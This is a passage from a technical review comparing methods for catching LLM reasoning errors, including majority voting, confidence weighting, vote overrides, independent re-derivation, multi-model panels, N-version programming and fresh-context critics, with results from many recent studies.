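Althoubi explains this with a second effect that works in the opposite direction. When most chains are right, the vote is right almost regardless of how the errors are distributed. Their distribution can matter only on problems where fewer than half the chains are right, which the paper calls the danger zone. Switching reasoning on reduced the share of problems in this zone from 37% to 14% on average. On this account, reasoning makes voting less useful in the danger zone but also leaves fewer problems there. The evidence for the second claim is stronger than for the first. When some chains were right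 but fewer than half, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but the reasoning models had so few such problems that the gap could be chance.

### Hard questions

On hard questions, the model's most common answer is often wrong, and when it is, adding votes makes the result worse. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond. Two small models without long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single chain with that of a vote over 64 chains.

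Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains per question were larger than the losses. If each chain has a 20% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving a particular wrong one, voting lowers accuracy by almost 20 points, to near zero. If the right answer has a 40% chance and is the most common answer, voting can raise accuracy by almost 60 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

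Bahuguna fixed the prediction in advance and confirmed it on 151 held-out questions, so the pattern isn't an artifact of how the data was chosen. It may not hold for other models, though, because Llama's accuracy with one chain was hardly better than guessing among four options, and neither model reasons at length. In Althoubi's experiment, fewer than half of the smaller Qwen3 model's chains were right on 47% of GPQA questions without reasoning, and still on 34% with it.

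Agreement among the chains doesn't reliably show when a model leans toward a wrong answer, so users can't depend on it to decide when to skip the vote. On questions where at least three quarters of the chains agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna has no explanation for why agreement is such a poor guide. Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates errors can't fully explain it, since these two models don't have a reasoning mode.

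Larger models show the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Agreement correlated with correctness everywhere, but only weakly. The largest model agreed with itself the most, reaching at least 80% agreement in 77% of its results on GPQA Diamond, but 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. In a smaller check with Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

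Some of this agreement seems to come from the order of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, the accuracy of the mid-sized GPT-4.1 model fell from 50% to 29%, and the same answer won under every order on only 35% of the questions. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but a preference for certain positions would push every sample toward the same option. A few questions also seem to have the wrong reference answer, which makes the models look worse than they are. Asking the mid-sized model for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

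### Weighting votes by confidence

In confidence-weighted voting, each chain's vote counts in proportion to the model's confidence in it, usually measured from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Wang and colleagues tested this when they introduced self-consistency. Weighting each chain by its length-adjusted probability scored 74.1% with PaLM on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had assigned all its chains about the same probability, so their votes had similar weights.

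Althoubi ran the broadest test, comparing seven ways of weighting votes with a plain vote on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even without that correction, only five looked significant, and chance alone could produce up to 14. The weighted and plain votes gave different answers in only 1.5% of cases, and in those the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of the signals, a high probability on the answer token, was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

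Bahuguna's data suggest a reason. In a second set of Qwen samples, he looked at the token where the model names its chosen option and compared that letter's probability with that of the next most likely letter. Even in chains that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically favored by odds of about 780 million to one. By the time the model names an option, the preceding text has almost entirely determined which one it will be. Across questions, right answers had very high odds somewhat more often than wrong ones. But Bahuguna found no such difference among chains answering the same question, which are the chains a vote has to choose between.

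Two papers provide contrary evidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) combines weighting with filtering, so that only the most confident chains vote, in some settings just the top 10%. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses the way confidence changes along a chain and reports an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting, with larger gains on harder problems. These results don't directly contradict Althoubi's, which cover eight samples per question and no filtering, since discarding 90% of the chains requires many to start with. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) fits this reading, because with 128 chains per question the standard confidence weights changed the result only marginally unless the filter removed 90% of the chains. With eight or 16 chains, there is little reason to use anything but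 a plain count, but with hundreds, filtering may be worth testing.

### Rescues and regressions

Another way to improve on the vote is to let some further procedure overrule it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call any such change of answer an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and a regression if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. It can also swap one wrong answer for another. With *R* rescues and *D* regressions over *N* questions,

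change in accuracy = (R − D) / N

Counting rescues and regressions separately is useful because the net change doesn't show how many correct answers a procedure turned wrong. Ten rescues with no regressions and 60 rescues with 50 regressions both give a net gain of ten, but few people would want to rely on the second procedure for a single important question.

A procedure that chooses among existing answers can succeed only if the right one is among them. Ma and Zhang drew 16 chains for each of 150 recent competition problems from each of three open reasoning models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 chains in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, even a perfect judge of those chains could not have picked the right answer.

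Ma and Zhang next generated eight new attempts per problem and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the new attempts were more chains from the same model, overrides occurred in 1% of cases if five of the eight had to agree, and never if seven did. On problems where the original vote was wrong, the new chains mostly split among several answers, and in 31% of cases at least five of them gave the same wrong answer as the vote. One would expect this if the chains share a bias.

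Results were better when the model wrote programs to compute the answer and those programs were run. Requiring five of eight programs to agree produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases, and requiring six produced 2.6 rescues and no regressions. Ma and Zhang also had one of the models predict what its programs would print instead of running them. At the same level of agreement, running the programs led to 15 overrides and a gain in accuracy, while the predictions led to no overrides. Those 15 overrides concern only five different questions, but they suggest that part of the benefit comes from execution. Running a program keeps the model's biases out of the arithmetic, but the program can still contain the model's misreading of the problem. Ma and Zhang also let a different model supply the new attempts, which helped weaker models but never clearly beat using the stronger model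 alone.

Overriding the vote is hard to do well without outside help of this kind. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, tried many ways for small models to correct a vote over 24 of their own chains, including reviewing the answers, judging between groups of chains and scoring how coherent the reasoning was. Most of these lowered accuracy. Coherence was a poor guide because a wrong interpretation of a problem can still lead to coherent chains.

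The procedure that worked keeps the winner of the original vote unless there is strong evidence against it. The model first describes how each of the two leading answers interprets the problem. It then solves the problem again, sometimes after writing its own interpretation and sometimes with one of these descriptions as a guide. The program adds up the logarithms of the vote ratios from the original chains and the new attempts, giving less weight to attempts that often end in a third answer. It changes the answer only if the total favors the runner-up. In one example, the original vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer. The new attempts favored the runner-up by 13 to 8 and by 4 to 0, so the program switched to the runner-up, which was correct.

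Across three models and three mathematics benchmarks, this procedure made 168 overrides. Of these, 78 changed a wrong answer to a right one (rescues), 35 changed a right answer to a wrong one (regressions), and 55 replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain was 43 right answers over 6,267 votes, or about 0.7 percentage points. Although the procedure was designed to be cautious, it caused about one regression for every two rescues, and it needed many additional chains.

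### When another sample is worth its cost

Adding samples to a vote only makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win. The number of samples needed depends on how far that answer leads the runner-up. If the model gives its most probable answer 60% of the time and the runner-up 20%, a vote over nine chains picks the most probable answer in over 90% of cases. If the figures are 45% and 35%, a rough calculation gives 82% with 64 chains and 96% with 250. Large samples therefore help mostly when the top two answers are close, and they improve accuracy only if the most probable answer is correct.

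The gains from voting level off early. In Bay and Yearick's data, the vote on MATH-500 stopped improving noticeably after about 64 chains, and Cai and colleagues found that 56 chains did no better than 24 on GSM8K. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped sampling as soon as the chains agreed used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Agreement is therefore a reasonable signal to stop sampling, since further samples would probably return the same answer, but it is a poor signal of whether that answer is right.

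A single long reasoning chain may also be more accurate than a vote over several shorter chains, while using fewer tokens. In Althoubi's MATH-500 results, the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on got 94.8% right with one chain of about 5,300 tokens. With reasoning off, a vote over eight chains got 89.4% right and used about 9,600 tokens in total. The larger model showed the same pattern. On problems like these, longer reasoning should take priority over voting, though voting over a few long chains can remove some of the remaining errors.

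If something outside the model can recognize a right answer, such as a proof checker or a good set of tests for code, one correct chain is enough, however many others are wrong. On the 500 problems where Llama-3.2-1B's vote stalled at 45%, at least one of the 256 chains was right on 88%, and that share was still growing as Bay and Yearick added samples. With a reliable checker, it can therefore make sense to draw hundreds or thousands of chains. Without one, eight to a few dozen are usually enough to find out what the model tends to answer, and if that answer is wrong, further chains will most likely repeat it.

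## What does solving the problem again independently add?

Independent re-derivation means solving the problem again and comparing the new solution with the earlier one. It can expose a bias shared by all samples only if the new attempt differs in more than the random draw. In the experiments so far, changing the model helped more than changing the method, but even models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

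### Three kinds of second attempt

The simplest option is to ask the same model again and tell it to use another method. For example, a model that first counted cases one by one might use a formula the second time. It is then unlikely to repeat a mistake in the casework, but any factual errors it learned and any misreading of the question will carry over. A different model may not share all of those factual errors.

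A model can also check a proposed answer by working backwards from it. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) describes a simple version for school mathematics. Suppose Anna has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils, and a chain ends with the answer that 52 are left. A program replaces one number in the question, here the 5, with *x*, adds that 52 pencils are left, and prompts the model to find *x*. The model gets 5, which matches the original number. If the chain had made an arithmetic mistake and ended with 54, *x* would be 62/12, which doesn't match. However, a misreading can survive this check. If the model misreads the question as saying that Anna receives 8 pencils, it answers 68, and the same misreading then gives *x* = (68 − 8)/12 = 5, so the wrong answer passes.

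*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) has the model judge whether the proposed answer and the question's conditions can all be true when the question has no number to hide. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) works backward from a solution's conclusion to check whether the question and established facts justify it. Such checks are less independent than a fresh solution because the checker knows the answer it is supposed to reach.

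### Comparing two derivations

Suppose two derivations count the two-digit numbers divisible by 3 or 5. One finds 30 multiples of 3, 18 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, which gives 30 + 18 − 6 = 42. The other finds 30, 19 and 6, which gives 43. The different totals show only that at least one derivation is wrong. Comparing the intermediate counts traces the disagreement to the multiples of 5, and listing those from 10 to 95 confirms that there are 18. If the question had been whether there are more than 40 such numbers, both derivations would have answered yes, and comparing only the final answers would have missed the mistake.

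To compare derivations this way, each solver has to state its intermediate results explicitly, for example by ending each step with a named quantity and its value. A person or another model then matches the quantities that mean the same thing, finds the earliest mismatch, and poses the disputed claim as a separate, small question. Until that question is answered, everything after the mismatch is in doubt. *BiVerify* (2026) similarly stops treating later claims as reliably supported once an earlier one fails. A prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes the comparison in the solving process. It has the model split a problem into self-contained parts, with the option of having a second call solve each part from reworded instructions. A part solved twice is accepted only if both results agree. However, the more two methods differ, the fewer intermediate quantities they share, and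 sometimes only the final answers can be compared.

How much agreement is worth depends on how easily two wrong derivations coincide. Suppose each derivation is right with probability *p*, their errors are independent, and two wrong derivations give the same result with probability *c*. Then

P(right | agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)² · c)

If *p* is 0.8 and the question is yes/no, two wrong answers always coincide, so *c* is 1 and agreement raises the probability of being right from 80% to 94%. If wrong results coincide only one time in 20, it rises to 99.7%. Several matching numbers are therefore much better evidence than one matching verdict. These figures assume independent errors, but two derivations that start from the same misconception can match at every step.

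### Different methods for one model

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried varying the solution method in AIMO 3, a competition for AI systems with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The open model GPT-OSS-120B attempted each problem up to eight times and could run Python code. A vote that gave more weight to confident attempts then decided the answer. The standard instructions for every attempt were to explore, plan and verify. Nitarach changed the instructions for some or all attempts, telling the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

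| Instructions for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All standard | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 standard, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 standard, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All backwards | 39 |
| All classify | 36 |

The experiment counts against any large gain from varied methods, but its numbers are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety made the results worse. Each alternative ran only once, and the standard runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. A single run can be misleading, as with an instruction to write code first, which scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

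One of Nitarach's explanations is that at a temperature of 1, the model already takes different approaches when given identical instructions. If so, varying the instructions should help more at a lower temperature, but at 0.5 the equal mix solved 36 problems and the standard instructions 38, again in single runs. A more convincing explanation is that the alternative instructions were weaker. Used alone, they averaged about 37, so mixing them in gave up some accuracy for variety.

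Nitarach also reports that errors on the same problem were negatively correlated, but this result is an artifact of the formula and doesn't show that variety has no correlation to remove. The formula compares the attempts on one problem with that problem's own success rate. For *N* attempts with mixed results, it always gives −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts. It can't detect the correlation across problems that limits a vote.

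Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also with eight attempts, solved an average of 31.0 problems over three runs. A better way of choosing among answers could also have helped somewhat, since the larger model's best run solved 42 problems, while a set of 20 attempts included the right answer to about 45.5.

The alternative instructions may have changed too little. They kept each problem's wording the same. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, relabelling and shuffling the question made the answers vary far more than raising the temperature did. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, new attempts helped when the model's programs were run, but in AIMO 3 every attempt could already run code.

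### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found shared errors on four-option questions, which have only three wrong answers each. Their larger dataset covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8, so most of the overlap exists even between models that share neither. Buyers may not always know how closely two models are related. On the smaller dataset, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

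Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. For two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of questions, κ is 0.36. The full measure uses the probabilities models assign to the options rather than just their choices. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty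 doesn't explain much of the trend.

Faulty questions explain some of the overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong in MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks Goel and colleagues used. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. But the 160 questions are little more than 1% of the benchmark, too few to account for most of the shared errors.

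Newer models show the same pattern on another task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, against 0.20 for five small open models, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. In a wider group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40).

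The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. On a second set of pairs, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel beat those three by 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker models make different mistakes partly because they make more of them, so the extra independence doesn't always improve accuracy.

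In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions, and their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time. That is almost ten points above the average model but below the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. The paper attributes the shortfall to the models' tendency to choose the same wrong option. Differences in accuracy probably contributed too, since the weakest model scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

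At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's view that the group had the knowledge to answer but voting failed to select the right answers.

### A panel that beat trained verifiers

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports better results for a panel of models. In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Each member of a four-model panel (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) also solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or the other members' work. A program then returned the solution whose answer matched the most panel members' answers.

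Liu compared this procedure with a plain vote among the 12 solutions and with several trained verifiers that read each solution. The table includes a process reward model and an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution one score. The last row shows the result of choosing a right answer whenever the 12 solutions contained one.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
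|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the 12 solutions | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Process reward model (72B) | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| Outcome reward model (72B) | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Panel of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The panel clearly beat the process reward model on MATH-500. Its lead on each AIME set was two problems out of 30, and its lead on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance. The panel also takes more compute, because each member must generate a full solution, while a process reward model only scores an existing one.

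Besides different errors, the panel's success could also reflect some members being better at these problems than Qwen. When the panel answered the AIME 2024 problems directly, it scored 70%, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%. Liu therefore also compared panels of different models with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. The panels of different models did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. The evidence that different errors alone produce a large gain therefore comes mainly from the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

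Liu also measured the error correlations directly. They averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different companies. Moving to other companies' models thus removed only about a third of the correlation. To work out what this implies for a panel, Liu treats each problem's difficulty as random and derives the probability that all *M* models give the same wrong answer:

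P(all give the same wrong answer) = sᴹ · Πⱼ₌₀ᴹ⁻¹ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that the others also tend to give. The product after sᴹ is the probability that all the models are wrong. Four independent models that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on 0.16% of problems. With a correlation of 0.47, they would all be wrong on 6.4%, which is 40 times as many. If *s* is 0.5, all four would give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems, and this rises toward 6.4% as *s* approaches 1.

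In Liu's data, all four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and none of the AIME problems, but on 4% of a set of olympiad problems, 3% of GPQA Diamond and 14% of MMLU-Pro. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 77% on GPQA Diamond.

Liu examined the six GPQA questions behind that 3%. On two, the models' answer was right but in a format the grading program didn't recognize. On another, about a particle accelerator, all four models counted the accelerating phases the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, but the reference answer is 3,536. Comparing their intermediate claims probably wouldn't have exposed this error, because the models used the same setup and got the same result.

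The contrast with the Colombian benchmark comes partly from the type of question. Liu's largest gains were on problems where a model has to work out a number, and wrong answers to those tend to differ from each other. The benchmark's legal questions mostly test recall, and each has only three wrong options. Hossain and colleagues' judges had only two choices, so any two wrong judges necessarily agreed. The same would be true of two wrong verdicts on whether an act was permissible.

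Liu mainly compares a panel with repeated samples from one of its members, while the Colombian study compares it with the best member. Liu acknowledges that a panel doesn't beat its best member when the members differ greatly in strength. Someone who knows which model is clearly best for a task should therefore rely on that model's answer. A panel is more useful when nobody knows which model is best, or when disagreements among its members can show which answers need a closer look.

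### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a vote on their outputs. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. To test whether they do, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

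For each input, a program produced 240 intermediate results and a yes/no launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of these 241 results differed from the output of a trusted reference program. Comparing only the launch decisions would probably have hidden many of the faults.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more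 than one student forgot one of the two cases. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed shared faults and concluded that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The same fault appeared in all three languages and in programs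 by agents from different companies.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures; the other 47 averaged 173. When two programs in a group shared the circle fault, the group's voted output had the same fault.

Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not count on chance to make the versions differ, but they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. They pointed to hardware designers, who study how components fail together and change their designs accordingly. A few tests with three points almost in a line, where the two circles differ most, would expose the circle fault with less work than writing a 49th program.

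## Does a critic without the original conversation find more errors?

A fresh-context critic looks for errors in a finished text without solving the problem again or seeing the conversation that produced the text. In the best-controlled experiment so far, hiding the conversation barely changed how many errors a critic found in the text itself. There is better evidence for using a fresh session for a second review. Several mathematics systems also get good results from checking proofs in a separate call, but they changed more than the context.

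### What the critic sees

Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed an early related method, Chain-of-Verification, in 2023. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions separately from the draft, and then revises. Unlike that answering step, a fresh-context critic reads the draft.

In Cross-Context Review, Song's version of the procedure, the user copies only the finished text into a new session and adds a standard prompt to check whether the facts are right, whether the text contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything important is missing. The critic lists each fault with its location, a description, its severity and a suggested fix. The user then takes the list back to the original session or to another new one.

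Leaving out the conversation removes earlier wrong attempts, which can bias later reasoning towards them. It also cuts what the critic has to read from more than 50,000 tokens to about 5,000, by Song's estimate. But the critic can't see anything the user and the model agreed on. Suppose the user asked the model to judge the man with the ashes only by the harm he did. A fresh critic may well object that the argument never defends this restriction, which is a fair point about the text but doesn't help this user.

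The critic usually doesn't see the model's private reasoning either. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes and checks proofs. They noticed that when they separated the model's final text from its reasoning, the model recognized flaws it had overlooked while writing. One of their explanations is that a long chain of reasoning lends misleading support to a wrong solution. However, a critic that sees only the polished proof can't tell which steps began as guesses.

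Withholding the request is riskier. One attempt at the ashes case called the dead friend the man's sister. If an answer repeats that mistake throughout, it is internally consistent, and only a critic who has the original question can see the error. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *QED* that models writing proofs sometimes changed the problem without saying so, for example by proving only a special case. Their verifier therefore receives the original problem and compares it word by word with what the proof claims to show.

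A new session also hides who wrote the text, which should help with models that correct a user's errors but not their own, but the critic still runs on the same weights. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told where they came from. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own, even after adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fooled every model. A judge that accepted another model's error half the time would therefore accept its own 70 to 90% of the time. Even when models solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible one 79% of the time. Larger models working on text may do better.

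### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Researchers score a critic with three numbers:

precision = real errors reported / all faults reported

recall = real errors reported / all real errors in the text

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a text contains five errors and the critic reports four faults, two of them real, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and the F1 score is 44%. A critic who objects to every sentence gets high recall but low precision, and F1 is low when either is low.

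Song used 30 Korean texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a business-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
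| Same session, single review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two. The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session. Its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance, and its lead over the fresh review with the request wasn't significant either.

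The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the fresh review beat all three alternatives, but it tested only the first of the three runs. In that run the fresh review scored 37.2%, and in the other two it scored 25.0% and 23.7% and did not come first. Song later found that in one run of the single same-session reviews, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so nobody can confirm that they are unedited model output. The revised version excludes that run. Including it would make all three leads significant.

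Even the surviving result may have a cause other than context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reproduces the prompt for the second review, which asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not yet criticized. Recall was lower after the second review than after the first, which suggests that the score covers only what the second review reported. If so, steering the model away from errors it had already found would have lowered its score in any session. The language also differed, with many of the fresh reviews in English and most of the others in Korean.

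### When the conversation contains the requirements

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, ran a better-controlled test on 47 public software design documents. Each document had nine planted defects and came with a scripted conversation in which a developer and a model settled the design. Every reviewer was a fresh session of the same Claude Opus model. Some received only the document, while others also received the conversation, presented as their own earlier exchange.

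| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The error is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one document, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design set the limit at five minutes. A reviewer without the conversation could not notice this. The 0.2% is therefore unsurprising, especially since Farrag deliberately kept only conflicts that reviewers had missed in trials without the conversation. The other two rows are more informative. The two kinds of reviewer did almost equally well on visible errors, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 4.5 points in either direction. Reviewers who saw the conversation also found about a third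 of the missing decisions.

This counts against the idea that any knowledge of the conversation makes a reviewer miss errors. A fresh session could still help in other conditions, because Farrag's conversations contained sound decisions rather than false starts, most were only about 2,000 words long, and the reviewers had not written the designs. A wrong solution in the conversation can mislead a reviewer, as Cheng and colleagues' drafts showed. The sensible compromise is to give the critic the original request and a list of agreed decisions, but leave out the arguments and earlier attempts. Farrag also suggests a short record of decisions, but hasn't tested one.

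Planted errors are also easier to find than many real ones. Farrag included 11 older documents, each with a real defect that its developers later corrected. Reviewers with the conversation found three of these defects, and reviewers without it found four.

### Repeated rounds

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second review finds errors the first one missed, using the same 30 texts and again Claude Opus 4.6. After the first review, a new session reviewed the text again. In some cases it also received questions from the first review, with or without answers from a session playing the author. The table gives averages per text, with the findings of both rounds pooled.

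| Procedure | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second review sees the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Second review sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Second review sees only the text | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

These scores are higher than in the earlier experiment because Song changed the program that matches findings to planted errors. The program also counts repeated findings against precision, which penalizes two reviewers who never saw each other's work and so could not avoid repeating it. Merging the repeats would raise precision in the last row to about 24%, still well below the 34% a single review would get with its repeats merged too.

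Song blames the false alarms on pressure to find something new once the real errors have run out. That pressure can't fully explain them, because a second reviewer who sees only the text doesn't know that anyone has reviewed it before. This reviewer added about 4.5 false alarms per text, slightly fewer than the first reviewer's 5.2. But it found few errors that the first had missed, so it raised about ten false alarms for each new error. In a pilot where the second reviewer did see questions and answers, it sometimes criticized the answers instead of the text. Telling it not to do so helped only a little.

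Keeping only the faults that at least two of three separate fresh reviews reported gave an F1 of 39.3%, the best in the experiment but barely above the 37.6% for a single review. Voting removes some false reports, but it also discards real errors that only one review reported.

More elaborate procedures haven't done better. Google's Elephant-Goldfish plugin, which Farrag also tested, puts a design through five review stages and merges the results. Without access to the conversation, it found 44.9% of the planted defects and took five times as long as a single fresh reviewer, which found 50.4%.

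Another round of review may be more useful if the reviewer looks for a different kind of error, though the evidence for this is only an anecdote. Song had fresh sessions review a draft of the Cross-Context Review paper itself. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session focused on the references and found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries, all of which the earlier session had missed.

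### Critics from other developers

A critic from another developer has different weights, which should help if the model that wrote the text can't detect its own mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song gave the same 30 texts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 at 32.3%, but this was not significantly higher than the 28.6% from a fresh Claude session. Flash scored 24.0%, lower than the fresh Claude session.

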